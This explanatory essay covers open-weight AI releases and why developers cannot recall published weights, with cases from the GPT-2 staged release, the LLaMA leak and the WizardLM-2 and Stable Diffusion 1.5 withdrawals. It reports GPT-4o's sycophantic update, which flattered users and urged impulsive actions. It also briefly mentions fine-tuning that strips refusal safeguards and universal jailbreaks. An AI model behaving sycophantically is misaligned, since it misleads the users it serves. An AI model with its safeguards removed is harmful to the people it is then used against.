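# Open-weight AI releases as a way to catch up with rivals, and the loss of the ability to recall a model

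## What a developer can still change after releasing a model

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest models have a trillion or more of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls or has authorised. Users reach it through an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's are closed.

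Companies trailing the leaders in AI have published model weights to win users and to weaken rivals that sell access. They have also come close to the leaders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. But publishing weights is irreversible. A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it for every user. Once the weights are public, the developer can correct only its own copy, and other people's copies stay as they are until those people choose to change them. The developer has lost recall, the ability to end the use of a released model, or to replace it with a corrected version, everywhere it runs.

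### What is in the file

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and running it costs something in between. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, takes up about 1.3 terabytes and needs processors costing $256,000 or more. People can rent such hardware, and some of the smaller models that DeepSeek made from R1 run on a personal computer. DeepSeek made those by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation needs only the outputs, so it also works on closed models.

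A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, then trains it further in a stage called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT's base model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training.

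All of this adjusts the same set of numbers. Somebody who has the file can therefore fine-tune the model again and undo the refusals, for far less than the original training cost. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that thousands of open-weight text models exist whose makers fine-tuned them specifically to disable safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, whether it sits inside the weights, as refusal training does, or around them.)

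People often call open-weight models "open source", but most don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a separate one for AI. Under it, anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight developers publish neither. Llama, for example, comes with a restrictive licence and with code to run the model but not to train it. The difference between open-weight and open-source matters a great deal to researchers tracing the source of a bias, but much less for recall, because a licence can forbid a use without stopping the file from running.

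### Controls that need a server, and controls that need the only copy

After release, a closed developer can still monitor use, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, retrain the model, roll it back to an earlier version, or withdraw it. The first three are possible because every request passes through the developer's machines, and the last three because everyone uses a copy that the developer holds.

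A developer that offers a model through an API can monitor what users ask for and look for patterns of misuse, but it receives no data when the model runs on somebody else's computer. Casper and colleagues add that outside researchers also find it hard to learn how far an open-weight model has spread and what people do with it. A lack of recorded misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety when nobody can record it.

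Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before the user sees it. A developer can change them without changing the model. It can also publish them alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable. Published filters protect honest businesses that run them, but the people they were meant to stop can simply leave them off.

On a hosted service, customers need accounts, so the developer can check who they are, limit how many requests they send, and ban them. A developer releasing open weights might try to keep similar control by making people apply before they download the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, judged this requirement unreliable as a technical mechanism because approved users can share the file, though it still creates some barrier.

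Developers of open-weight and closed models can both train a corrected version, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users install it. Many presumably will, but companies that built products on the faulty version will have the fault in those products until they switch. How much this matters depends on the fault. Most users will want a fix for bad medical advice, but if the model helps with something dangerous, the users of most concern have every reason to keep the old version. Rollbacks have the same limit, since the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend that users download an earlier version.

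A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off access to it, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. For an open-weight model, the nearest equivalent is removing it from the sites that distribute it, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but notes that motivated ones can still find copies that others saved or posted elsewhere.

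A developer can still run its open-weight model as its own service, and many do. On that service it keeps all six controls, including the ability to filter, ban users, update the model or turn it off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about Z.ai, a Chinese developer that can guard its hosted service but not the copies that others run on their own hardware. Other companies that host the same weights decide for themselves whether to adopt an update.

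The developer of a closed model can repair a failure, but may not notice it or act on it. The same article cites the nonprofit Far.ai, which found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and Solaiman and colleagues note that this can override safety training even when the customer means no harm. Developers also keep control of a closed model only while its weights stay secret. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, but a developer could not recall a stolen model any more than a published one.

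### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update shows the repair working. The company began sending out the update to the model, which it served in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

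The cause lay in the reward signals. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and both the tests and a trial with a small number of users mostly looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the favorable results, which it later called the wrong decision. Recall matters most for faults like this one, because OpenAI learned how serious it was only from use at full scale.

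Each step of the repair relied on usage data, control of the system prompt, or the ability to switch between versions, which a developer has when it runs a model on its own servers but not when others run the published weights. Casper and colleagues compare the episode with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's own open-weight model, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not have reversed in the same way. The comparison concerns OpenAI's ability to reverse a release and doesn't show that gpt-oss needed reversing.

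A developer that can patch a model can also change it without warning its users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the company changed the model and then changed it back. It had not announced the first change in advance. Someone running a local copy can keep the same version for as long as they like, and Solaiman and colleagues list this stability among the benefits of running a model oneself. Defenders of open weights can therefore reasonably count the developer's loss of this power as a gain.

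### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI had faced the problem of irreversible release six years earlier. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), but declined to publish it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI was concerned people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead, and in May it described a plan called staged release, in which it would publish a family of models gradually, smallest first, and study the effects of each before deciding on the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the time between stages as time to analyse risks and benefits.

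OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasing sizes, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Meanwhile it gave four research organisations access to the full model. Researchers at Cornell reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, after a person had picked out the better samples, against 83% for real New York Times articles. That made OpenAI more cautious. Cornell later had people score the credibility of text from three of the sizes, and the averages were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's own detector caught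 about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full weights on 5 November 2019 (the date given in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

In August OpenAI had written that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan for the largest one. OpenAI could not recall any size once it was out, but releasing the model in stages let it hold back the next size. That option ended on 5 November, when it released the full GPT-2. Anything people learned about the full model later could inform decisions about other models but could not undo its release.

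The evidence from the early stages was also a weak guide to the risks of larger models. Little misuse of a small model may only mean that the model wasn't very useful, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

Other developers' progress also limited what waiting could achieve. In May, one of OpenAI's reasons for publishing the second size of GPT-2 was that many others could train a similar model. This was an early form of reasoning by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger language models.

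A developer can also stage a release by offering a hosted service first and the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend studying such methods because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it still has the controls of a closed model. Staging might well catch a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, though someone planning serious misuse could wait for the weights. The developer must also keep the weights secure in the meantime. Stability AI tried a staged release in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

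### Three claims about the effects

The larger argument over open weights is about how such releases affect everyone other than the developer, and it depends on three claims.

A capable open-weight model may put competitive pressure on developers who keep their weights private, pushing them to cut prices, release sooner, publish weights themselves, or spend less effort on safeguards. In 2023 Solaiman found that large companies were becoming more closed, and thought it unclear whether openness elsewhere would push them to change. Two years later Solaiman and colleagues described competitive pressure from DeepSeek-R1, and listed pressure to deploy faster and reduce friction for users among the factors that affect how developers manage risk. These effects are different, and a price cut is weak evidence about safety. Showing that an open-weight release caused any of them takes more than showing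 that the effect came afterwards.

The mechanics make it easier to establish that a developer cannot recall released weights, but it remains uncertain how much this matters in practice and whether testing before release can make up for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, because risks spread irreversibly once the weights are out.

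The last claim is that open-weight releases gradually loosen the release standard. A developer's release standard is the most capable model it will release with given safeguards. It loosens when the developer accepts more capability behind the same safeguards, or weaker safeguards on the same capability. The proposed mechanism is that each developer compares its next release with the models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up this way even if each one looks acceptable. A more capable release does not by itself show loosening, since the safeguards may have improved along with the model. A rewritten safety policy does not show it either if the developer would have released the same models with the same safeguards under the old policy.

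## 2023 and 2024: Attempts to take released weights back

OpenAI published GPT-2 knowing that it could not take the model back. Three other developers later tried to withdraw weights that were already out: Meta in 2023, and Microsoft and the image-software company Runway in 2024. Microsoft acted within hours and Runway after about two years, so comparing them gives some idea of whether acting quickly helps. In a fourth case, Meta could rely only on the terms of its licence.

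### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, in February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and Meta meant it for researchers only. Meta reviewed applications one by one and sent approved applicants a download link and a non-commercial licence. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta gave the model to 4,000 researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

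On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of the full model on the message board 4chan. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server to switch off. The leaker accidentally included a personal download link from Meta. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, discovered that the link downloaded the weights from Meta's servers much faster than the torrent did, and he publicized it. Meta shut the link within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a complete copy on a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for downloads, so closing the link, the only part of the leak Meta controlled, delayed downloaders very little.

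Meta then turned to copyright law. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, it sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), asking the site to remove the repository where Presser had published a download script. Other users had copied the repository, and Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403. Hugging Face received a similar request, which osanseviero posted publicly on the site in *Legal issue(s)*.

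According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider, the user targeted by the GitHub takedown filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not seem to have taken the matter further. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the site restores material 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the copyright owner sues. A takedown notice can therefore keep material offline for as little as two weeks if the user contests it. After that the developer has to go to court, where it may need to establish that copyright protects model weights at all.

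The repository was still on GitHub in February 2026, according to SourcePulse's *llama-dl*. It held a script rather than the weights, so its survival doesn't prove that Presser's copy can still be downloaded. But the repository's page, shawwn's *llama-dl*, gives the torrent's address, and Presser wrote there in March 2023 that the torrent would stay available.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to restrict access "felt a bit like Swiss cheese" (Goldman 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). At the time, Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). But Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called the result "the worst place of all", because ordinary people still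 had little access while any malicious actor who went looking could get the model (CyberScoop, *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*).

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about LLaMA. They said Meta had apparently failed to assess the risks in any meaningful way and should have known the model would spread. They noted that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a son asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. They asked what Meta had done to track the model's distribution and use, and requested copies of any takedown notices. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but argued that developers could update and control centralised models more effectively, "at least at this stage" of the technology.

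Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter for VentureBeat's article *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open research at a staff meeting that week. Meta does not appear to have published answers to the senators' questions.

The senators could cite only modest misuse of LLaMA. People had used it to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI lab, told VentureBeat that the release was not an unacceptable risk. Manning argued that it had made little difference to how far such models spread, because a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had just published a better one. This argument about marginal risk is stronger for June than for March, when LLaMA leaked, because the better model had not yet been published. At the time of the leak,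 CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model available to the public.

### Two withdrawals in 2024

After the leak, developers built other models on LLaMA. One was WizardLM, from Microsoft and Peking University. OSAI Index's *WizardLM* dates it to April 2023 and lists it as based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. A year later, there was also an attempt to recall its successor.

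On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, which they had fine-tuned from a model by the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a post the next day, quoted by Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing, and was now completing it quickly. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), summarising a report in The Information, described the rule the team had broken, which required the Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it could carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content.

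Several people had already downloaded the weights and put them back on the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 online before Microsoft withdrew it. It published results for the missing test in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, where it also invited readers to try the model.

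WizardLM-2 may well have been harmless, and none of this shows that it would have failed Microsoft's test. But developers want to be able to recall a model partly for cases where they don't yet know whether it is safe. After the weights had been public for a few hours, Microsoft could still run the test, but it could no longer stop people from using the model if the result was bad.

The third case involved a more serious harm, the production of child sexual abuse imagery. Runway had created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, and the weights had been public since 2022. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) described the model as particularly implicated in producing such imagery, and reported that Hugging Face and other platforms hosted models that may have been trained on real abuse images. Runway removed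 the model's main repository from Hugging Face in August 2024. It is less clear whether it did so because of the abuse imagery, which the magazine raised only as a question.

An ownership dispute had already threatened the repository. Hugging Face had flagged the repository in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on its site about an earlier takedown request, because Runway and Stability AI might both have claims to the model. By the time Runway itself removed the repository, copies were easy to make and many people had reason to want one.

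A replacement was up on the same site, Hugging Face, by early September 2024. Its page, *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. The figure can fall because it counts only recent downloads. It also includes automatic downloads by software, so it is a poor measure of how many people downloaded the model. Two more copies on Hugging Face, titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, were online in July and August 2026, two years after the removal. Both uploaders described their copies as replacements for Runway's.

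### When only the licence is left

A developer that deliberately publishes weights may still object to particular uses. In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that institutions linked to China's army had built on Meta's Llama models. Six researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had described a chatbot called ChatBIT in a paper that June. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta said this broke its terms, which forbid military use.

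The paper did not specify the chatbot's exact purpose, and a 13-billion-parameter model was small by the standards of 2024, so the case is weak evidence that Llama gave China's army anything important. It is better evidence that breaches of a licence are hard to detect. The first public sign of this breach was the researchers' own paper, published five months before Reuters reported it. If they had not published it, Meta would have had no technical means of noticing the breach.

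Accounts differ on which Llama model the Chinese researchers used. The Reuters text in Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* names Llama 2, which Meta had published for anyone to download, so the researchers would only have had to ignore a condition of use. The Decoder's account names Llama 13B, without the "2", which would point to the model that leaked. In that case, Meta's takedown requests of 2023 had failed to keep the model from a foreign army's researchers.

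RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that Meta's policy for Llama 3 also bans military applications, and that the ban remains hard to enforce. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw no way to keep China out because Chinese and American scientists work together so closely, according to the Reuters text carried by Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. On that view, keeping Llama's weights private would not have changed much either.

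### Why the copies survive

Deleting a model's official page stops new downloads only from that page. Anyone who already has the file can upload it again, as several people did with WizardLM-2 after it had been public for a few hours. The developer can send a notice to each new host, but it has to find the hosts first, and a torrent has no host to notify. The expense of distributing a huge file might once have limited the number of mirrors. Presser had expected fees of thousands of dollars until Cloudflare's free downloads removed them.

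The copies also stop matching the original. LLaMA's four sizes together had about 118 billion parameters and took up 235 billion bytes, or two bytes per parameter. At that rate the largest size needs about 130 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte processor of the kind common in data centres. People therefore use quantization, which stores each number less precisely. At one byte per parameter, the same model takes about 65 gigabytes and fits on one processor. By 5 March, two days after the leak, a user whom Presser quoted was running the largest LLaMA this way on one rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

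Quantization makes a model cheaper to run but also harder to trace. A hosting site that wanted to block a withdrawn model could calculate a short fingerprint of the file and refuse any upload that matched. This would catch exact copies but not quantized versions, which behave almost the same but contain different bytes and so have different fingerprints. To catch those, the site would have to compare the weights or test the behavior of every uploaded model.

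People fine-tune copies of a released model and publish the results under new names, sometimes without the original's refusals. WizardLM and ChatBIT both began as Llama models. Deleting the original doesn't affect these models, because each has a full set of weights. Smaller add-ons still need the original's weights, but any copy will work. Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 broke the address in the code samples for a ByteDance image model that relied on it. In September 2024 a user called CaioXapelaum proposed a two-line fix in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated* (2024).

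Finally, the model runs without an internet connection, so its developer can't disable it by shutting down a server, as the maker of a phone app sometimes can.

### What removal does achieve

Removal still hinders people who don't search hard for another copy. In July 2025, nearly a year after Runway deleted its repository, the user aki0327 was still trying the old address. In the thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 took the error for a licence problem and asked Hugging Face to reset it. The obstacle lasted only until another user replied with the address of an identical copy. Measuring how many people gave up would require download figures from both before and after the removal. Downloads fell during 2025, but that may simply reflect the model's age, since much better image generators existed by then.

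A withdrawn model also loses its maintainer. Runway will not fix the model's code, answer questions about it or warn users of newly found faults. Volunteers can do some of this, and they run the main replacement for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which labels the model as deprecated. Losing support probably matters most to companies, which need someone to contact when a product breaks.

Companies also have more to lose from ignoring a legal demand. The Llama 3 licence lets Meta end it after a breach and require the deletion of every copy, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. A large business would probably comply with such a demand, because it has a known address and money that a court could award to Meta. Small projects sometimes comply too. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* describes one that removed its Llama-based models in May 2026 after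 a notice sent on Meta's behalf, but set up its own mirrors. Deleting a model's page, however, doesn't require anyone else to delete their copies. Cloudflare's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-img2img* documentation still listed a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a hosted service in August 2026.

Withdrawal probably fails less often than these cases suggest. Journalists wrote about these models because they were famous or in heavy demand. If a developer deletes an obscure model that nobody has copied, the withdrawal succeeds but goes unreported. Larger models may also be easier to withdraw, because fewer people can store and run a model with a trillion parameters than one with 65 billion, the size of the largest LLaMA. That should reduce casual copying, though a well-funded group needs only one copy.

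None of the developers did everything it could to take its weights back. Microsoft and Runway deleted their own pages, but replacements appeared on the same site. No case tests what would happen if the big hosting sites jointly refused a model and its descendants, or if a government made it illegal to distribute one. Such measures could plausibly cut ordinary use a great deal, while doing much less about torrents and private copies. Meta came closest to testing this, but it did not pursue the matter after GitHub restored the repository. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use.

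## 2023 and 2024: Why Meta gave Llama away

In March 2023 Meta asked websites to take LLaMA down. Four months later it published the next version itself, and by July 2024 it had published a model that roughly matched the best closed ones. Meta charged nothing for the download, although such models are very expensive to train.

A simple explanation is that Meta had little to lose by giving Llama away. It earned its money from advertising, and for most of this period its models trailed those of companies that sold access to theirs. If Meta published its models because it was behind, it should have become less willing to publish as it caught up. But Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he expected Meta to take the lead the following year and that it was still committed to openness.

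### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained a fourth, with 34 billion, but held it back because it had not had time to test it enough for harmful behaviour. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the largest Llama 2 scored about as well as GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT, but far below GPT-4, which OpenAI charged for. Meta reported scores of 68.9% for Llama 2, 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

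Llama 3 followed in April 2024. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. This time Meta reported MMLU scores of 88.6% for Llama, 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single exam on which every leading model scores nearly 90% is a crude measure, but Meta had clearly closed most of the gap in a year.

The licence let most businesses use Llama 2 for free, but not Meta's largest competitors. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) described this as a move to lock out rivals, and mentioned TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Because only user numbers from before the release counted, a start-up that later passed the limit could keep using the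 model. Meta kept the clause in the *Llama 3.1 Community License* and the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, with a new date each time.

Llama 2's licence also banned using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, so developers could not distil it into a competing one. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, but required anyone who published a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama". That makes sense for a company that cares more about wide use of its technology than about copying.

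### What Zuckerberg said Meta would gain

Zuckerberg explained his reasons in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. For Meta's own sake, he did not want its future products to depend on an AI model that a competitor controlled the way Apple controls the iPhone, through which Meta reaches many of its users. He wrote that building services within Apple's rules had been one of his formative experiences, and he complained about the fees Apple charges developers and the products it had blocked.

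This is a good reason for Meta to train its own model, but a private model would have given it the same independence. Zuckerberg argued that Llama had to become a standard. A model gets cheaper and more useful when other people write tools for it and chipmakers tune their hardware to it, which they would not do if Meta were its only user. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced the closed versions of Unix that large technology companies had developed. He wrote that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers had standardised on them.

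He also argued that Meta was giving up very little. He expected competition to stay intense, so publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes the letter: "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Unlike a company that depends on such sales, Meta would not lose revenue by publishing its weights.

In 2023 Zuckerberg said he did not expect "a large amount of revenue in the near term" from Llama but hoped for some eventually, according to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025). The 700-million-user clause allowed for that, because any company above the limit had to reach an agreement with Meta before reselling Llama.

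*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024) reported sceptics' view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model. This is close to a strategy that the programmer Joel Spolsky described in 2002 as commoditising a complement. Two products are complements if people use them together, as with cars and petrol. Cheaper petrol makes cars more attractive, so a carmaker might even pay to turn petrol into a commodity, meaning something that many interchangeable suppliers sell at close to cost.

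The newsletter A Letter a Day calls the AI version "layer defense", in which a company with a profitable business in one layer of the industry funds free software in another. Its example is Nvidia, which sells the processors that AI models run on and is investing $26 billion in open-weight models. The strategy suits Nvidia well because anyone who downloads a free model needs processors to run it. The link to Meta's business is weaker, because a free Llama doesn't directly make anyone look at more advertisements, though it may lead people to make more content for Meta's apps. Meta stood to gain mostly as a user of AI, since it wanted a good, cheap supply for itself. *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, a 2025 paper, similarly contrasts OpenAI, for which a leading model is the business goal, with Meta, which may treat AI as a tool for other goals.

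### "We Have No Moat"

Before Llama 2 existed, an engineer at Google, a closed developer, argued in an internal document that Meta was winning. The document leaked on a public Discord server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. (A moat, in business, is whatever stops competitors from taking a company's customers.) Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated the document inside Google in early April, about a month after the LLaMA leak.

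In the memo, Sernau described how fast outsiders had improved the leaked model. Many used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. These updates can be thousands of times smaller than a full one, cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes, and can be stacked on top of each other. Within four weeks of the leak, a group from several universities had released Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA that cost $300 to train. Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted Google product if a free one was just as good. He called Meta "the one clear winner" because people around the world were building on its design and it could use their improvements directly in its products. He advised Google to publish the weights of some of its own small models.

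The evidence that the free models were just as good was weak. Vicuna's makers had used GPT-4 to grade its answers, a method that Sernau called suspect, and had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Because Vicuna was a cheap imitation that depended on ChatGPT's output, it did little to show that ChatGPT had no moat. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told The Verge, in an interview carried by TechYes, that he thought the document was real but its conclusions were wrong. In Habibi's comparison of MMLU scores, closed models stay ahead from GPT-3 onwards, but by a shrinking margin.

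The memo shows that free weights worried a senior engineer at Google, but it doesn't show that Google was losing customers to them. In February 2024, Google started publishing small models, called Gemma, while keeping its best ones closed. This is roughly what Sernau had recommended, though it is not known whether the memo influenced the decision.

### When opening a model pays

A follower might open a model when a leader would not. In a simplified case, a company can either sell access to its model or publish the weights. Publishing ends the sales but brings other benefits, such as free improvements by outsiders.

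| Invented example, in billions of dollars | Earned by staying closed | Gained by opening | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5 | 1 | Stay closed |
| Follower | 0.2 | 0.5 | Open |
| Follower after catching up | 2.5 | 1 | Close |

The leader would gain $1 billion from opening its model and the follower $0.5 billion, because more people want to build on a better model. The leader stays closed because opening would lose it $5 billion in sales. The follower would lose only $0.2 billion, so opening is worthwhile. In the last row, the follower has caught up and the two companies split the $5 billion market. Opening would now gain the follower $1 billion but cost it $2.5 billion in sales, so it should keep its next model closed.

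Zuckerberg's letter contains two possible replies. The first is that if competition is fierce enough, prices fall and even an excellent closed model earns little. In the example, the follower should keep opening its models if its share of sales drops below $1 billion. The second is that Meta doesn't sell access, so it has no sales to lose. This reply is weaker, because a company with one of the best models can start selling access to it. A later revision of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta did so in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which it offered through an API without publishing the weights.

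Habibi works out a fuller version of this choice. In that theory, a technology company has a model that is better than the best free one, and it also owns some share of all the applications that could use such a model. In each period it can sell access and wait, or publish the model for good. If it stays closed, only its own work improves the model:

q′ = q + ψK

Here q is the model's quality now, q′ is its quality in the next period, K is the computing power the company spends, and ψ is how efficiently that spending improves the model. If the company publishes the model, outsiders' computing power, K\*, helps too, with an efficiency of φ:

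q′ = q + ψK + φK\*

The company earns more from its own applications as q rises, so it weighs the faster improvement it would get from opening its model against the sales it would lose. It also takes into account that it can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. Habibi proves that if opening and staying closed are worth the same at some lead over the best free model, the company opens its model when its lead is smaller than that and keeps it closed when its lead is larger.

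The share of applications a company owns also affects whether it opens its model. A company with few applications gains little from a better model and needs the revenue from selling it. One that owns most of the applications can improve the model by itself. The companies most likely to open their models are in between, and Habibi suggests that even the technology giants belong there, because language models have so many uses that no company owns more than a modest share of them.

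Habibi then checked the prediction about quality against 86 models with known or estimated MMLU scores. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model for each 10 points by which it beat the best open model available at the time. For-profit developers were less likely than others to open their models, but among them "Big Tech" companies were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so. That category contained only Google, Microsoft and Meta, so Meta's behaviour may account for much of the result. These are correlations, and a developer might also keep its best models closed for safety reasons.

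Other work also finds that better models tend to be less open. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose model another company adapts for a special purpose. If the developer opens the model, it gives up its share of the revenue but gains a better reputation. As the model's initial performance rises, the developer generally prefers to keep it closed, even if the gain in reputation is fairly large. Jamison and Yu scored the openness of 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI on criteria such as the licence and how much the developer disclosed about the training data. They found that openness declined as models approached the frontier. By their estimates, greater openness attracts more developers to a weak model, but the effect shrinks as quality rises and reaches zero at a quality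 score of about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median model scored 0.17 and the best 0.58. They suggest that the strongest models are too large for most people to run themselves, so the freedom to do so is less valuable.

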